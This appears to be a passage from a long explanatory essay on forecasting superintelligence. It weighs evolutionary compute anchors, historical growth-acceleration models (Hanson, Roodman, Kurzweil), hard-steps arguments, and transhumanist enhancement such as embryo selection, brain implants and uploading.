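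Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar calculation for evolution eight years earlier. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, that makes 10²⁴ neurons. They multiplied this by ten to include other animals, which gives 10²⁵. A very simple simulation of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. To repeat a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to perform about 10³⁷ operations per second.

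The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10¹⁶ operations per second. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, and at that pace closing the gap would have taken about 140 years. Depending on how detailed the model of neurons is, Shulman and Bostrom give a range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, though their own inputs seem to put the lower end nearer 10³⁴.

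Engineers could avoid much of this work. Evolution wasn't directed at intelligence, and much of it went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. It also kept producing mutations that had always been fatal. Shulman and Bostrom think a better-designed search might reduce the work by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they see no good way to tell which.

Evolution was slow when measured in years, but it performed an enormous number of operations, most of which contributed nothing to intelligence. If people build a superintelligence with far fewer than 10⁴¹ operations, they will have searched more efficiently than evolution did, not just used faster machines.

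### Was Earth lucky?

Both calculations assume that what happened on Earth is a fair guide to what evolution needs to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom warn that it may not be. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, any species that wonders about its origins would find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet. So the evolution of intelligence on Earth doesn't show that it evolves easily.

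This could raise the evolution anchor. If only one planet in a thousand produced intelligence in the time Earth took, repeating the process reliably would require simulating about a thousand Earths, increasing the anchor from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations. The time intelligence took to evolve on Earth may also be unrepresentative, because we know it for only one planet, and we could not have observed that planet unless evolution had succeeded there.

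How serious the problem is depends on a dispute in philosophy. In one thought experiment, God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. You are one of them and don't know how many others there are. On the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of whatever group exists, so heads and tails remain equally likely. On the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence that many people exist, so tails is 100 times as likely as heads.

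The self-indication assumption favors hypotheses on which more observers exist, and many more planets would have observers if intelligence evolved easily. The assumption therefore implies, almost regardless of the biological evidence, that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little. On the self-sampling assumption, our existence is not evidence either way, and we have to look for evidence that doesn't depend on our existence.

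The best such evidence comes from animals outside our own line of descent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories and the ability to use tools, and crows and elephants also evolved intelligence independently. People could exist even if none of these animals were clever, so these cases are evidence that some steps towards intelligence are not very hard. But all these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, and only one line reached human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence rules out many ways in which intelligence could be hard to evolve, but not all of them.

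### Does training resemble evolution or a lifetime?

Even with a perfect measure of biological evolution, we would need to decide which part of AI development to compare it with. Training adjusts the numbers in a model, a little at a time, to reduce its errors. This can be compared with evolution, because both produce a mind from something that had none. It is also like a child's learning, because both change a single mind in response to experience. If training corresponds to learning, then evolution corresponds to the work of the researchers who design the models and training methods.

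Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, took up this question to dispute the "sharp left turn", the forecast that an AI's abilities will at some point suddenly leap ahead. Its supporters argue that evolution slowly built human brains, which then learned so much faster than evolution that civilization arose in almost no time by evolutionary standards. They expect training to similarly produce a learning process inside the AI that is much faster than training itself.

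Pope answers that the human leap happened because culture let people keep what earlier generations had learned. Other animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and selection changes the next generation only slightly. AI training has no comparable loss to eliminate, because the model retains what it learns from one step to the next, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same sudden gain.

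Critics have made two main replies. The first is that Pope's biology is misleading. Many animals also learn from their elders, as young songbirds learn songs, so the end of this loss can't fully explain what happened to humans. The second is that the human case is still relevant even if there is a good explanation for it. It is an example of a slow process producing a much faster one, and people normally learn from past examples even when the details differ.

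The second reply seems right, but evolution shows only that such a leap can happen. That leap is a single case, and culture probably played a large part in it, so it is weak evidence of whether or when one will happen in AI.

Training a language model resembles both evolution and learning over a lifetime, but neither comparison fits closely. It is like evolution in that a model usually starts with random numbers and has to acquire what evolution gives a newborn child. It is more like a lifetime in that a single model goes through the whole process, with no population and no deaths. But unlike anything a person learns, the result can be copied exactly into the next model.

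The choice greatly affects forecasts. Cotra's evolution and lifetime anchors differ by 17 orders of magnitude. If effective computing power grew tenfold each year, as Google DeepMind's report describes, AI developers would need 17 years to get from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor. At the slower growth rate in Shulman and Bostrom's calculation, they would need more than a century.

### The comparisons that survive

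The lengths of the two cycles can be compared directly because both are measured in time. A human generation lasts about 25 years, about 120 times as long as the two and a half months between the two Claude releases. This difference is a good reason to expect AI to respond to new conditions faster than human genes do, but it doesn't measure how much either improves in each cycle.

Developers can also keep their gains more reliably than natural selection can. If a new model is worse, they can go back to the old one, whereas the finches could not return to their 1978 beaks when conditions changed again. A rate measured over a few years is therefore somewhat less misleading for AI than for finches. But progress can stop without reversing, as brain growth did for 800,000 years, and seven years of data can't show whether AI will plateau in the same way.

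Comparing either process with its own past also makes sense. METR can examine whether time horizons are doubling faster than before, and Gingerich can examine when brains grew and when they didn't, without converting brain volume into task length. Such comparisons still depend on the choice of tasks or fossils.

Finally, evolution shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible, even if it was extremely unlikely to evolve. But Shulman and Bostrom's warning does affect any attempt to infer from evolution how long engineers will need.

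## Extending the acceleration of the past to superintelligence

Another way to forecast a process is to compare it with its own past. For well over a billion years, the only life on Earth was microbes without a nucleus. People farmed for about ten thousand years before the Industrial Revolution, which began less than three centuries ago. If each stage comes faster than the last, the next should arrive soon and proceed faster still, and superintelligence is the obvious candidate.

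### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998, revised 2000) quantified this idea. It describes two million years of economic history as a series of growth modes, long periods in which the economy grew at a roughly constant exponential rate. Hanson mostly used the economic historian Brad De Long's estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce in a year. For most of history, nearly everyone lived close to subsistence, so De Long could estimate world product from population size.

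Hanson found three modes, which he called hunting, farming and industry, and added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he later rounded the doubling times to those in the table. The last column shows industry's 15-year doubling time divided by each speed-up.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Next doubling time if this speed-up recurs |
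|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 35 million years | – | – |
| Foragers | 250,000 years | 140 | 39 days |
| Farmers | 1,000 years | 250 | 22 days |
| Industry | 15 years | 67 | 82 days |

If the next speed-up is like one of the earlier ones, the economy will double every three weeks to three months. At one doubling a month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

The range of estimates for the next doubling time is wider than the table shows. In one version of his model, Hanson added exponential curves together. He needed four, including one with a doubling time of 58 years that he found hard to interpret. In the version he preferred, neighboring modes could help or displace each other, so three curves were enough. The two versions fit the data almost equally well, but the four-curve version gives a next doubling time of 18 days to four years, while the preferred version gives 1.3 to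 2.3 weeks.

The timing is even less certain. Hanson calculated ten possible dates for the next mode, from 1963 to 2162, using different versions of the assumption that the industrial mode will last for about as many doublings as earlier modes did. Three of those dates had already passed when he wrote.

Hanson's claims are cautious. They hold only if faster growth is possible and the next change resembles previous ones. In the abstract, he says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time of days. He had announced the idea in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), with a range of one month to four years. On his blog, he calls a doubling time of about a month a very rough guess. He also expects that growth this fast would hit fundamental physical limits within a few decades.

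The brain-size row is the weakest part of the table, because a doubling of brain size is not a doubling of economic output, as Hanson acknowledges. Without it, there are only two speed-ups to generalize from, and patterns are easy to find in so few cases. Hanson noticed, for example, that the best-known cycle of each era (ice ages, empires and business cycles) lasts roughly a quarter to a third of that era's doubling time, and said he had no idea why. Anyone who compares enough features of three eras will probably find some that match by chance.

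Archaeologists can check some of the model's implications about the past. If the model is right, growth sped up smoothly between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, without the sudden revolution in human behavior that many researchers had placed around 50,000 years ago. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson cites evidence that hunters made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought. This supports gradual change, but we can infer little from it about the size of the next speed-up.

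### One accelerating curve

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, replaces the separate modes with a single curve. David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, used estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. In the simplest form of his model, without random events or depreciation, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, *y*:

growth rate = *s* × *y*<sup>*B*</sup>

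The economy always takes the same time to double if *B* is zero, but doubles faster as it grows if *B* is positive. Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, so each doubling takes 68 percent (2<sup>−0.55</sup>) as long as the one before.

That is why the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. From 2019, the next doubling takes about nine years, the one after that six, then four, then three. The curve has infinitely many doublings left, but their lengths add up to only 28 years, so output becomes infinite in 2047. In Hanson's model the doubling time is fixed within each mode, so output on any given date is finite. Roodman points out that Hanson's model would also reach infinity if ever-faster modes kept following one another, but Hanson thinks it quite unreasonable to expect an endless series of them.

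*Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's less technical account for Open Philanthropy, explains why growth might accelerate. Its example is an economy with one unit each of labor, machinery, education and technology, which produces one unit of output per year. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to add one unit to each input. Doubling the labor, machinery and education doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output grows fourfold, to 4. This larger output is enough to add four more units of each input in the next generation, making six of each, and output grows ninefold, to 6 × 6 = 36. Technology causes the acceleration because everyone can use the same idea at once. AI that did research would strengthen this feedback loop, as in recursive self-improvement.

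Roodman does not expect output to become infinite. The time ideas take to spread is enough to prevent that, and growth may also use up something it depends on. When he added natural resources that the economy depletes to his model, simulated output shot up and then collapsed. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion in growth.

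In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar equation to world population and found that it would become infinite on November 13, 2026. But population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by the time Roodman wrote, which is a reason not to take such curves literally.

Roodman's own tests also found problems. When he fitted the model to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of its simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also unexpectedly high, while growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts. World output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, and the next doubling would have to take nine years to fit the curve. Hanson's preferred version has a similar problem, since it implies that the economy should have been doubling every 12 or 13 years by 2020.

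### How much do we know about ancient growth?

Both models rely on figures for periods when no one collected data. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examined the evidence for economist Michael Kremer's 1993 claim that, from the start of farming to the twentieth century, growth rates rose in proportion to the size of the economy. Garfinkel found that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book.

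Several of these studies also share data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Kremer and De Long both used the historical population estimates of Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Hanson took most of his figures from De Long, as did AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which finds that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy.

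The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a comment on Garfinkel's post, showed that the evidence for early acceleration depends heavily on the population estimate for the year 1. Suppose population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold in the preceding 10,000 years. Roodman's series starts with 4 million people, so there would have been 52 billion by the year 1. That is absurd, so growth must have accelerated. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth and 400 million people, which is high but not absurd. The evidence of early acceleration then largely disappears.

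Garfinkel concludes that a single change in growth around the Industrial Revolution explains the record at least as well as a long-standing trend. If so, there is only one well-documented acceleration, too few to show how often accelerations happen or how large they tend to be. Early growth rates are also averages over thousands of years, which can hide surges and collapses, just as long-term rates of brain growth do.

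Roodman replied in the comments that Garfinkel had tested too specific a claim. A growth rate exactly proportional to the size of the economy means that *B* is 1, but any positive *B* leads to infinity in finite time, including Roodman's own estimate of 0.55. He also objected that Garfinkel had not specified how large and how regular the random deviations from each trend should be. Without that, almost any curve can fit, because one can call any mismatch noise.

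But Roodman accepted that growth may accelerate in episodes, as his model's trouble accounting for nineteenth-century growth suggests, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are over. He also thought that episodes don't rule out something like a singularity, since further ones could follow ever more quickly. In a separate reply to Christiano, Garfinkel fitted an equation of the same form to population figures up to 1700 and found that they were consistent with exponents from about −0.2 to 0.5, a range that includes steady exponential growth.

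Roodman is right that *B* doesn't have to be 1, but a better statistical model can't make up for missing data. Christiano's main argument for continuous acceleration is that growth clearly sped up after 1500, when the data are better, and that three separate modes fit this period badly. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considers the whole record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. This record is a reason to take another acceleration seriously, but not to expect one by a particular date.

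### Kurzweil's milestones

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a list of events instead of economic output. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which forecasts a technological singularity in 2045, he plotted milestones from the formation of the galaxy to the decoding of DNA. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. On logarithmic scales, the points lie close to a straight line because the gaps shorten steadily.

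Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) asked why, on this chart, the singularity wasn't already imminent. Kurzweil replied by email that it isn't valid to extend a plot with two logarithmic axes. He was right about this, because an axis that goes from a thousand years ago to a hundred, ten and one never reaches the present, let alone the future.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, converted one of the plots into a rate, in milestones per year, and found that it closely follows

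rate = 2.054 ÷ (2029 − *t*)

where *t* is the year. This gives about one milestone per thousand years in the year 29, one per century in 1829, and infinitely many as 2029 approaches. Kurzweil had called the acceleration exponential, but an exponential curve never reaches infinity at a finite date. Andrey Korotayev does not expect infinity either. He interprets 2029 as roughly the point after which change will begin to slow down.

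A common objection is that people list recent events in more detail than ancient ones. Suppose a historian chooses milestones 16,000, 8,000, 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, and so on, halving the age each time. The gap after each milestone is then half its age, so the rate at a milestone in year *t* is 2 ÷ (now − *t*). This is almost exactly Korotayev's formula, with the historian's own time in place of 2029. A historian who did the same in the year 1000 would have found that the rate was about to become infinite then.

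The acceleration may be real, but the plot can't separate it from the effect of listing recent events more finely. Korotayev points to a second list, by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, which gives 2027. Panov compiled it independently, but he too was looking back from the early twenty-first century. Neither list has a clear rule for what counts, and biologists disagree even about the much shorter list of major transitions.

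The physicist Theodore Modis, whose articles supplied the data for the plot that Korotayev analyzed, rejects Kurzweil's conclusion. In an essay reproduced by Reconcilosophy (2018), he questions how reliable those data are. Modis argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that natural growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first but flattens as it nears a ceiling. An exponential that matches the early part of the curve is only 1 percent too high when growth has reached 1 percent of the ceiling, and 15 percent too high at 13 percent. Early data therefore contain almost no information about where the ceiling is, which is a problem for Modis's forecasts as well as Kurzweil's.

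Modis calculated that continued exponential change would require more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century. Korotayev's curve, also based on Modis's milestones, gives about three for the twentieth century and 0.6 for 2025. Nobody can tell which forecast came closer without agreeing on what counts as a milestone.

### Hard steps

Another way of looking at the timing of life's history shows no acceleration. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. The pace of evolution has no obvious connection with the life of a star. If intelligence usually evolved much sooner, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, so most planets never produce it, and those that do have been lucky.

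In Carter's model, intelligence requires one or more hard steps, each very unlikely to happen in the time available. The chance that *n* such steps have all happened by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*<sup>*n*</sup>. On planets where all the steps happen in time, the last one comes on average *n* ÷ (*n* + 1) of the way through the habitable period, which is halfway for one step and four fifths of the way for four. Scientists now think life on Earth may have only one to two billion years left, which puts humans 70 to 80 percent of the way through. Later versions of the model therefore usually have more steps than Carter's one or two.

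The model also predicts that hard steps will be spread roughly evenly. Suppose one step takes 100 billion years on average and another takes a trillion. On the rare planets where both happen within five billion years, they take about equally long, because an event that rare is almost as likely to happen early in the period as late. So we can't tell how hard the steps were from the gaps between them.

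Mills and colleagues compiled the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of complex cells, of animals and of *Homo sapiens*. They came 0.84 billion years apart on average, and the longest gap was two to three times the shortest. Hanson's doubling times, by contrast, shrink by a factor of more than two million. Part of the difference arises because the hard-steps list ends with *Homo sapiens* and so leaves out farming and industry.

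Some users of the model, including Hanson in another 1998 paper, took their hard steps from the list of major evolutionary transitions. Mills and colleagues call this a category error. A hard step must be both unlikely and necessary for human existence. A major transition, on the narrower definition they follow, is the origin of a new kind of evolutionary individual, which need not be unlikely or necessary for humans. Naked mole rat colonies, for example, qualify as a major transition but had no part in human origins. Humans could not have existed without photosynthesis that releases oxygen, yet it did not create a new kind of individual. The origins of life, complex cells and animals are on both lists, but the lists are not interchangeable. So even if superintelligence were a major transition, we could not use the spacing of hard steps to predict when it would arrive.

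### Waiting for the right conditions

Mills and colleagues also doubt that there were any hard steps. An event that seems to have happened only once may have happened several times, with most of the lineages dying out. For example, the amoeba *Paulinella* acquired a photosynthetic bacterium independently of the ancestors of plants. Biologists know of only three species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that this kind of acquisition had happened twice. The first lineage to take a step may also prevent others from following by occupying the available niche or changing the environment, as humans may have done to other hominins.

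In this view, evolution was slow because the environment had to change first. Humans need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently. The atmosphere has reliably had that much oxygen for only about the last 400 million years, or the last 9 percent of Earth's history. Open fires need about 88 percent of today's level. Earlier evolutionary steps had their own environmental requirements, so the order and timing of the steps may reflect how the planet changed. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. They suggest that astronomers could test it by looking for oxygen and signs of technology on Earth-like planets, since both should be rare if hard steps exist and common if they don't.

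Neither explanation supports a schedule in which each stage lasts a fixed fraction as long as the previous one. If luck determined when the steps happened, we can't use the gaps between them to predict when the next will come. If the steps had to wait for the environment, the next one depends on when its own conditions are met, which we can't infer from the oxygen level of the ancient atmosphere. Hanson similarly suggests that a faster growth mode may be impossible until the economy is large or dense enough, or until some key technology is cheap enough. For superintelligence, the conditions include computing power, electricity, training data and better methods. Recent trends in these are much better evidence about its timing than the length of the Stone Age.

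## Transhumanism: enhancing human beings

Transhumanism starts from people rather than machines. In *Transhumanism*, a short 1957 essay, the biologist Julian Huxley wrote that it was as if humanity had suddenly become "managing director of the biggest business of all, the business of evolution". Nobody had asked people whether they wanted the job, and they could not refuse it, because their actions would affect the future of life even if they didn't intend it.

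### From Huxley to the Transhumanist Declaration

Huxley thought people should use this position to develop human abilities, which science had hardly begun to explore. He suggested the name transhumanism for the belief that the whole species could do so, "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He expected that once enough people held this belief, humans would have a kind of existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, an early human whose fossils were found in China.

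His methods were mostly social. He wanted better education, more beautiful towns, limits on population growth, and techniques for spiritual experience that people could learn the way they learn dancing. He did not mention computers or implants. Others had already imagined more direct methods. In 1923, the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane predicted that genetics would make people taller, healthier and smarter, as Bostrom recounts in *A history of transhumanist thought* (2005).

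Huxley also wrote that the aim should be "quality of people, not mere quantity", and he supported eugenics, the attempt to improve a population's heredity. By then eugenics had a terrible record. Bostrom notes that American authorities forcibly sterilized some 64,000 people between 1907 and 1963, and that the Nazis murdered millions. Later transhumanists put much more weight on individual choice.

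The modern movement developed in California and on the early internet. Max More had moved to California from Britain and changed his name from O'Connor to remind himself always to improve. He and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Robin Hanson was a regular on the institute's email list. The group was libertarian at first. In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association to make the movement politically broader and more respectable among academics. Its two founding documents were the Transhumanist FAQ and *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), which had 22 authors, including More and Bostrom.

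In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More sees broad agreement among definitions of the term, but two that he quotes differ on whether people's lives must improve. His own, from 1990, refers to the "evolution of intelligent life beyond its currently human form", while the FAQ's refers to "fundamentally improving the human condition". A machine more intelligent than any person could satisfy More's definition even if people stayed as they were, but it would satisfy the FAQ's only if it made their lives better. Most of what transhumanists have proposed fits the FAQ's definition.

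### Longer life, greater ability and individual choice

Baily and colleagues hope to overcome "aging, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering, and our confinement to planet Earth". They want people to have wide personal choice over technologies that extend life, help memory and concentration, or affect reproduction. They also want to promote the well-being of everything that can feel, including animals and any future artificial minds.

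Bostrom gives the most developed account of where this could lead. In *Transhumanist Values*, he describes posthumans as "beings with vastly greater capacities than present human beings have". A later essay, *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman more precisely as a being with at least one central capacity, such as healthy lifespan, cognition or emotion, that greatly exceeds what any present human could reach without new technology. Someone who stayed healthy for 500 years would qualify, even with an ordinary memory.

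Bostrom supports human enhancement mainly because human biology may rule out ways of living and thinking that would be extremely worthwhile. A chimpanzee can't find out what it is missing by not understanding music or mathematics, and people may be in a similar position. Bostrom thinks society should promote only enhancements whose benefits don't depend on other people lacking them. A better immune system would be just as useful if everyone had one, whereas nobody would gain an advantage if everyone became ten centimeters taller.

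The emphasis on choice fits adults better than children. An adult can decide whether to have an implant, but parents decide which embryo to use. The philosopher Julian Savulescu argues that parents should choose the child likely to have the best life, and that others may persuade but not force them to do so. This protects the parents' freedom, although the child has no say, just as children have no say in who their parents are.

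### Choosing one embryo in ten

The three main proposals for making people more intelligent are embryo selection, brain–computer interfaces and uploading. Parents can already pay for embryo selection. In IVF, doctors fertilize several eggs outside the body. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents then choose which embryo to implant, and its DNA is not altered.

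In 2021, the company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby selected in this way, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. In June 2025, Nucleus Genomics began selling a $5,999 service that covers intelligence as well as disease, Scientific American reports in *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. Some parents pay up to $50,000, according to a *Wall Street Journal* figure quoted in UC Davis's magazine.

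Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos would give an average gain of about 11.5 IQ points over choosing at random, according to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016). Shulman and Bostrom assumed that embryos of the same parents differ with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, and that the genetic test could identify the best embryo. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.54 × 7.5 is about 11.5.

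Real scores are less accurate. If a score predicts a share *R*² of the variation in IQ, the expected gain is roughly

gain = *i* × 15 × √(*R*² ÷ 2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ in the population. The division by two reflects that the genetic variance among siblings is only about half that of the population. The factor *i* depends on the number of embryos, and is 0.56 for two, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate corresponds to a score that predicts half the variation.

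| Variation the score predicts | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 points | 2.8 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| 19% | 2.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| 33% | 3.4 | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

More embryos help less and less. With a score that predicts 19 percent, going from ten embryos to a hundred adds only 4.5 points.

Nucleus puts its current model at about 19 percent, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. The company estimates that the highest and lowest of ten embryos differ by 14.3 points on average. For parents who would otherwise pick at random, the expected gain is the difference between the highest embryo and the average one. By the company's method, that is about 7.2 points, a little under two thirds of Shulman and Bostrom's figure.

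Even 7.2 may be too high. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* simulated 100,000 families and found a gain of 6 points from ten embryos, even with the best polygenic score that studies of common genetic variants could ever produce. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, puts the upper limit at 9. Such limits depend partly on the quality of the intelligence tests. Gwern estimates that common variants explain at least 33 percent of the variation in existing test scores and would explain at least 44 percent with better tests.

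All these numbers come from models. Nucleus checked its predictions on about 40,000 British siblings of European ancestry, and nobody has followed selected children to adulthood. In September 2026, a US advertising watchdog found that the company's evidence did not show that it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus said it would appeal. In *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026), the American Society for Reproductive Medicine considers the method too unproven for clinics to offer even to reduce the risk of disease, and regards selection for intelligence as outside the scope of reproductive medicine. But the service is still on the market. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) describes Nucleus's predictions of height, eye color and intelligence.

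Many IVF patients also get too few embryos for a ranking to matter much, as ASRM points out, and the top-ranked embryo may not lead to a birth. *PEStimate*, a tool for predicting the effects of screening against disease, found that earlier models overestimated the benefits because they ignored the chance of failure. That chance also lowers the expected gain in IQ. Suppose parents have ten embryos and a score that predicts 19 percent of the variance in IQ, and each embryo they implant has an even chance of becoming a baby. If they implant the embryos in ranked order until one does, the expected gain falls from 7.1 points to 5.2.

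The gain for a whole population would be tiny at first. About one American baby in 40 comes from IVF. If each of them gained 7 IQ points, the average for all babies born that year would rise by less than 0.2 points. Among the selected children, the effect on exceptional ability would be more noticeable. About one person in 740 scores above 145 in a group with an average IQ of 100, compared with about one in 175 in a group with an average of 107 and the same spread.

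The delay is harder to avoid, because a child conceived at the end of 2026 will not turn 25 until 2052. Shulman and Bostrom expected the impact over 50 years to be "significant (but likely not drastic)", with larger effects if parents kept selecting for several generations.

They also described a possible shortcut called iterated embryo selection. Scientists would take stem cells from the best embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and repeat. Each round might take six months or less. If five rounds each added 11.5 points, they would add about 57 points in total in two and a half years, though later rounds would probably add less as the embryos became more alike. The resulting children would be less closely related to their parents, and scientists would have to guard against inbreeding. The children would also take as long to grow up as any others.

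Nobody can yet do strong germline engineering safely in humans. In *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, TsviBT (2025) argues that the main obstacle is giving an engineered cell the right chemical marks on its DNA, rather than improving genetic scores. These marks control the activity of the cell's genes, and the cell needs them to develop into a healthy baby. TsviBT considers several solutions plausible within two decades.

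### Connecting brains to computers

A brain–computer interface records signals from the brain, and sometimes stimulates it, so that a person can control or communicate with a machine directly. Unlike embryo selection, it can change an adult within months. But each implant requires surgery, so the technology can spread only as fast as surgeons can implant the devices and regulators can approve them. Once people have implants, better software could improve many of the devices at once.

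So far doctors have used these devices mainly to restore lost abilities. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, said in September 2025 that 12 people with severe paralysis had received its device, which lets them control a computer by thought. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported on a man who could barely speak because of ALS, a nerve disease. Electrodes in his brain picked up the signals for his attempted speech, and a computer turned them into words with up to 97.5 percent accuracy. He communicated at about 32 words a minute, only about a fifth of the speed of ordinary conversation.

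A faster connection between brain and computer might not make healthy people much more intelligent. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, although their senses take in about a billion. A very fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and each character carries about one bit because English letters are so predictable. If Zheng and Meister are right, the brain usually limits that speed more than the fingers do, and a connection that could carry a million times as much would go mostly unused.

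An implant that changed how the brain itself works would avoid this objection. In 2018, researchers improved the short-term memory of epilepsy patients by about a third. They stimulated the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, with patterns of activity recorded when the same patients had remembered successfully. This is closer to cognitive enhancement, but many of the patients already had memory problems, and a better score on a picture-matching test falls far short of a posthuman memory.

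### Moving a mind to a computer

Uploading would replace the brain with software. Bostrom describes three steps. A machine scans a brain in great detail, perhaps by photographing thin slices of it under microscopes. A computer reconstructs the network of neurons from the scan and combines it with models of how each type of neuron behaves. Another computer then runs the combined model. If this worked, the software would have the person's memories and personality, and could control a robot or live in a virtual world.

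The first upload would be very hard to make, but copying it would be very easy. Anyone with the file and enough computers could run a thousand copies, and run them faster than a brain. They could turn one upload of a good physicist into a department of physicists in an afternoon, whereas a selected embryo needs 25 years to mature. Uploading therefore has more in common with copying trained AI models than with other forms of enhancement.

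Brain scanning has progressed in small animals. In 2024 a large collaboration published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons, and another team used such a diagram to simulate the whole brain. When the team activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the simulation correctly predicted which neurons control feeding. But all its neurons behaved alike, and it could not learn. In 2025 researchers mapped more than 500 million connections between neurons in one cubic millimeter of a mouse's brain, a volume less than a millionth that of a human brain.

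Uploading a mind would also take more than a wiring diagram of the brain. Biologists have had one for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but decades later they still could not reproduce all of the worm's behavior from it, partly because the diagram does not show how strong the connections are or how chemicals in the brain change them. No one has uploaded a person or knows how soon it could be done.

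### Tool, posthuman or danger

The first of superintelligence's three roles in transhumanist thought is as a tool. Good called the ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make" because it could invent everything else, presumably including cures for aging and better brain scanners. A superintelligence might therefore deliver enhancements that human researchers would need a century to develop. But it could not make children grow up faster, and trials of life-extending drugs would still take years unless it could predict their effects without testing them on people.

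A superintelligence could also be a posthuman. The Transhumanist FAQ allows posthumans to be enhanced humans, uploads or entirely artificial minds. This usage is convenient for describing what such beings could do, but it obscures their different origins. Someone who gains a posthuman memory one implant at a time had a childhood, has parents and may have children. An artificial mind that a company trained from random numbers has none of these, even if it can do the same things.

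Transhumanists were early to see superintelligence as a danger. Bostrom's history quotes the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. It also describes Yudkowsky's attempts to work out how to program an AI that is friendly to people. Baily and colleagues warn of realistic scenarios in which humanity loses most or all of what it values, and list reducing existential risks among their urgent priorities.

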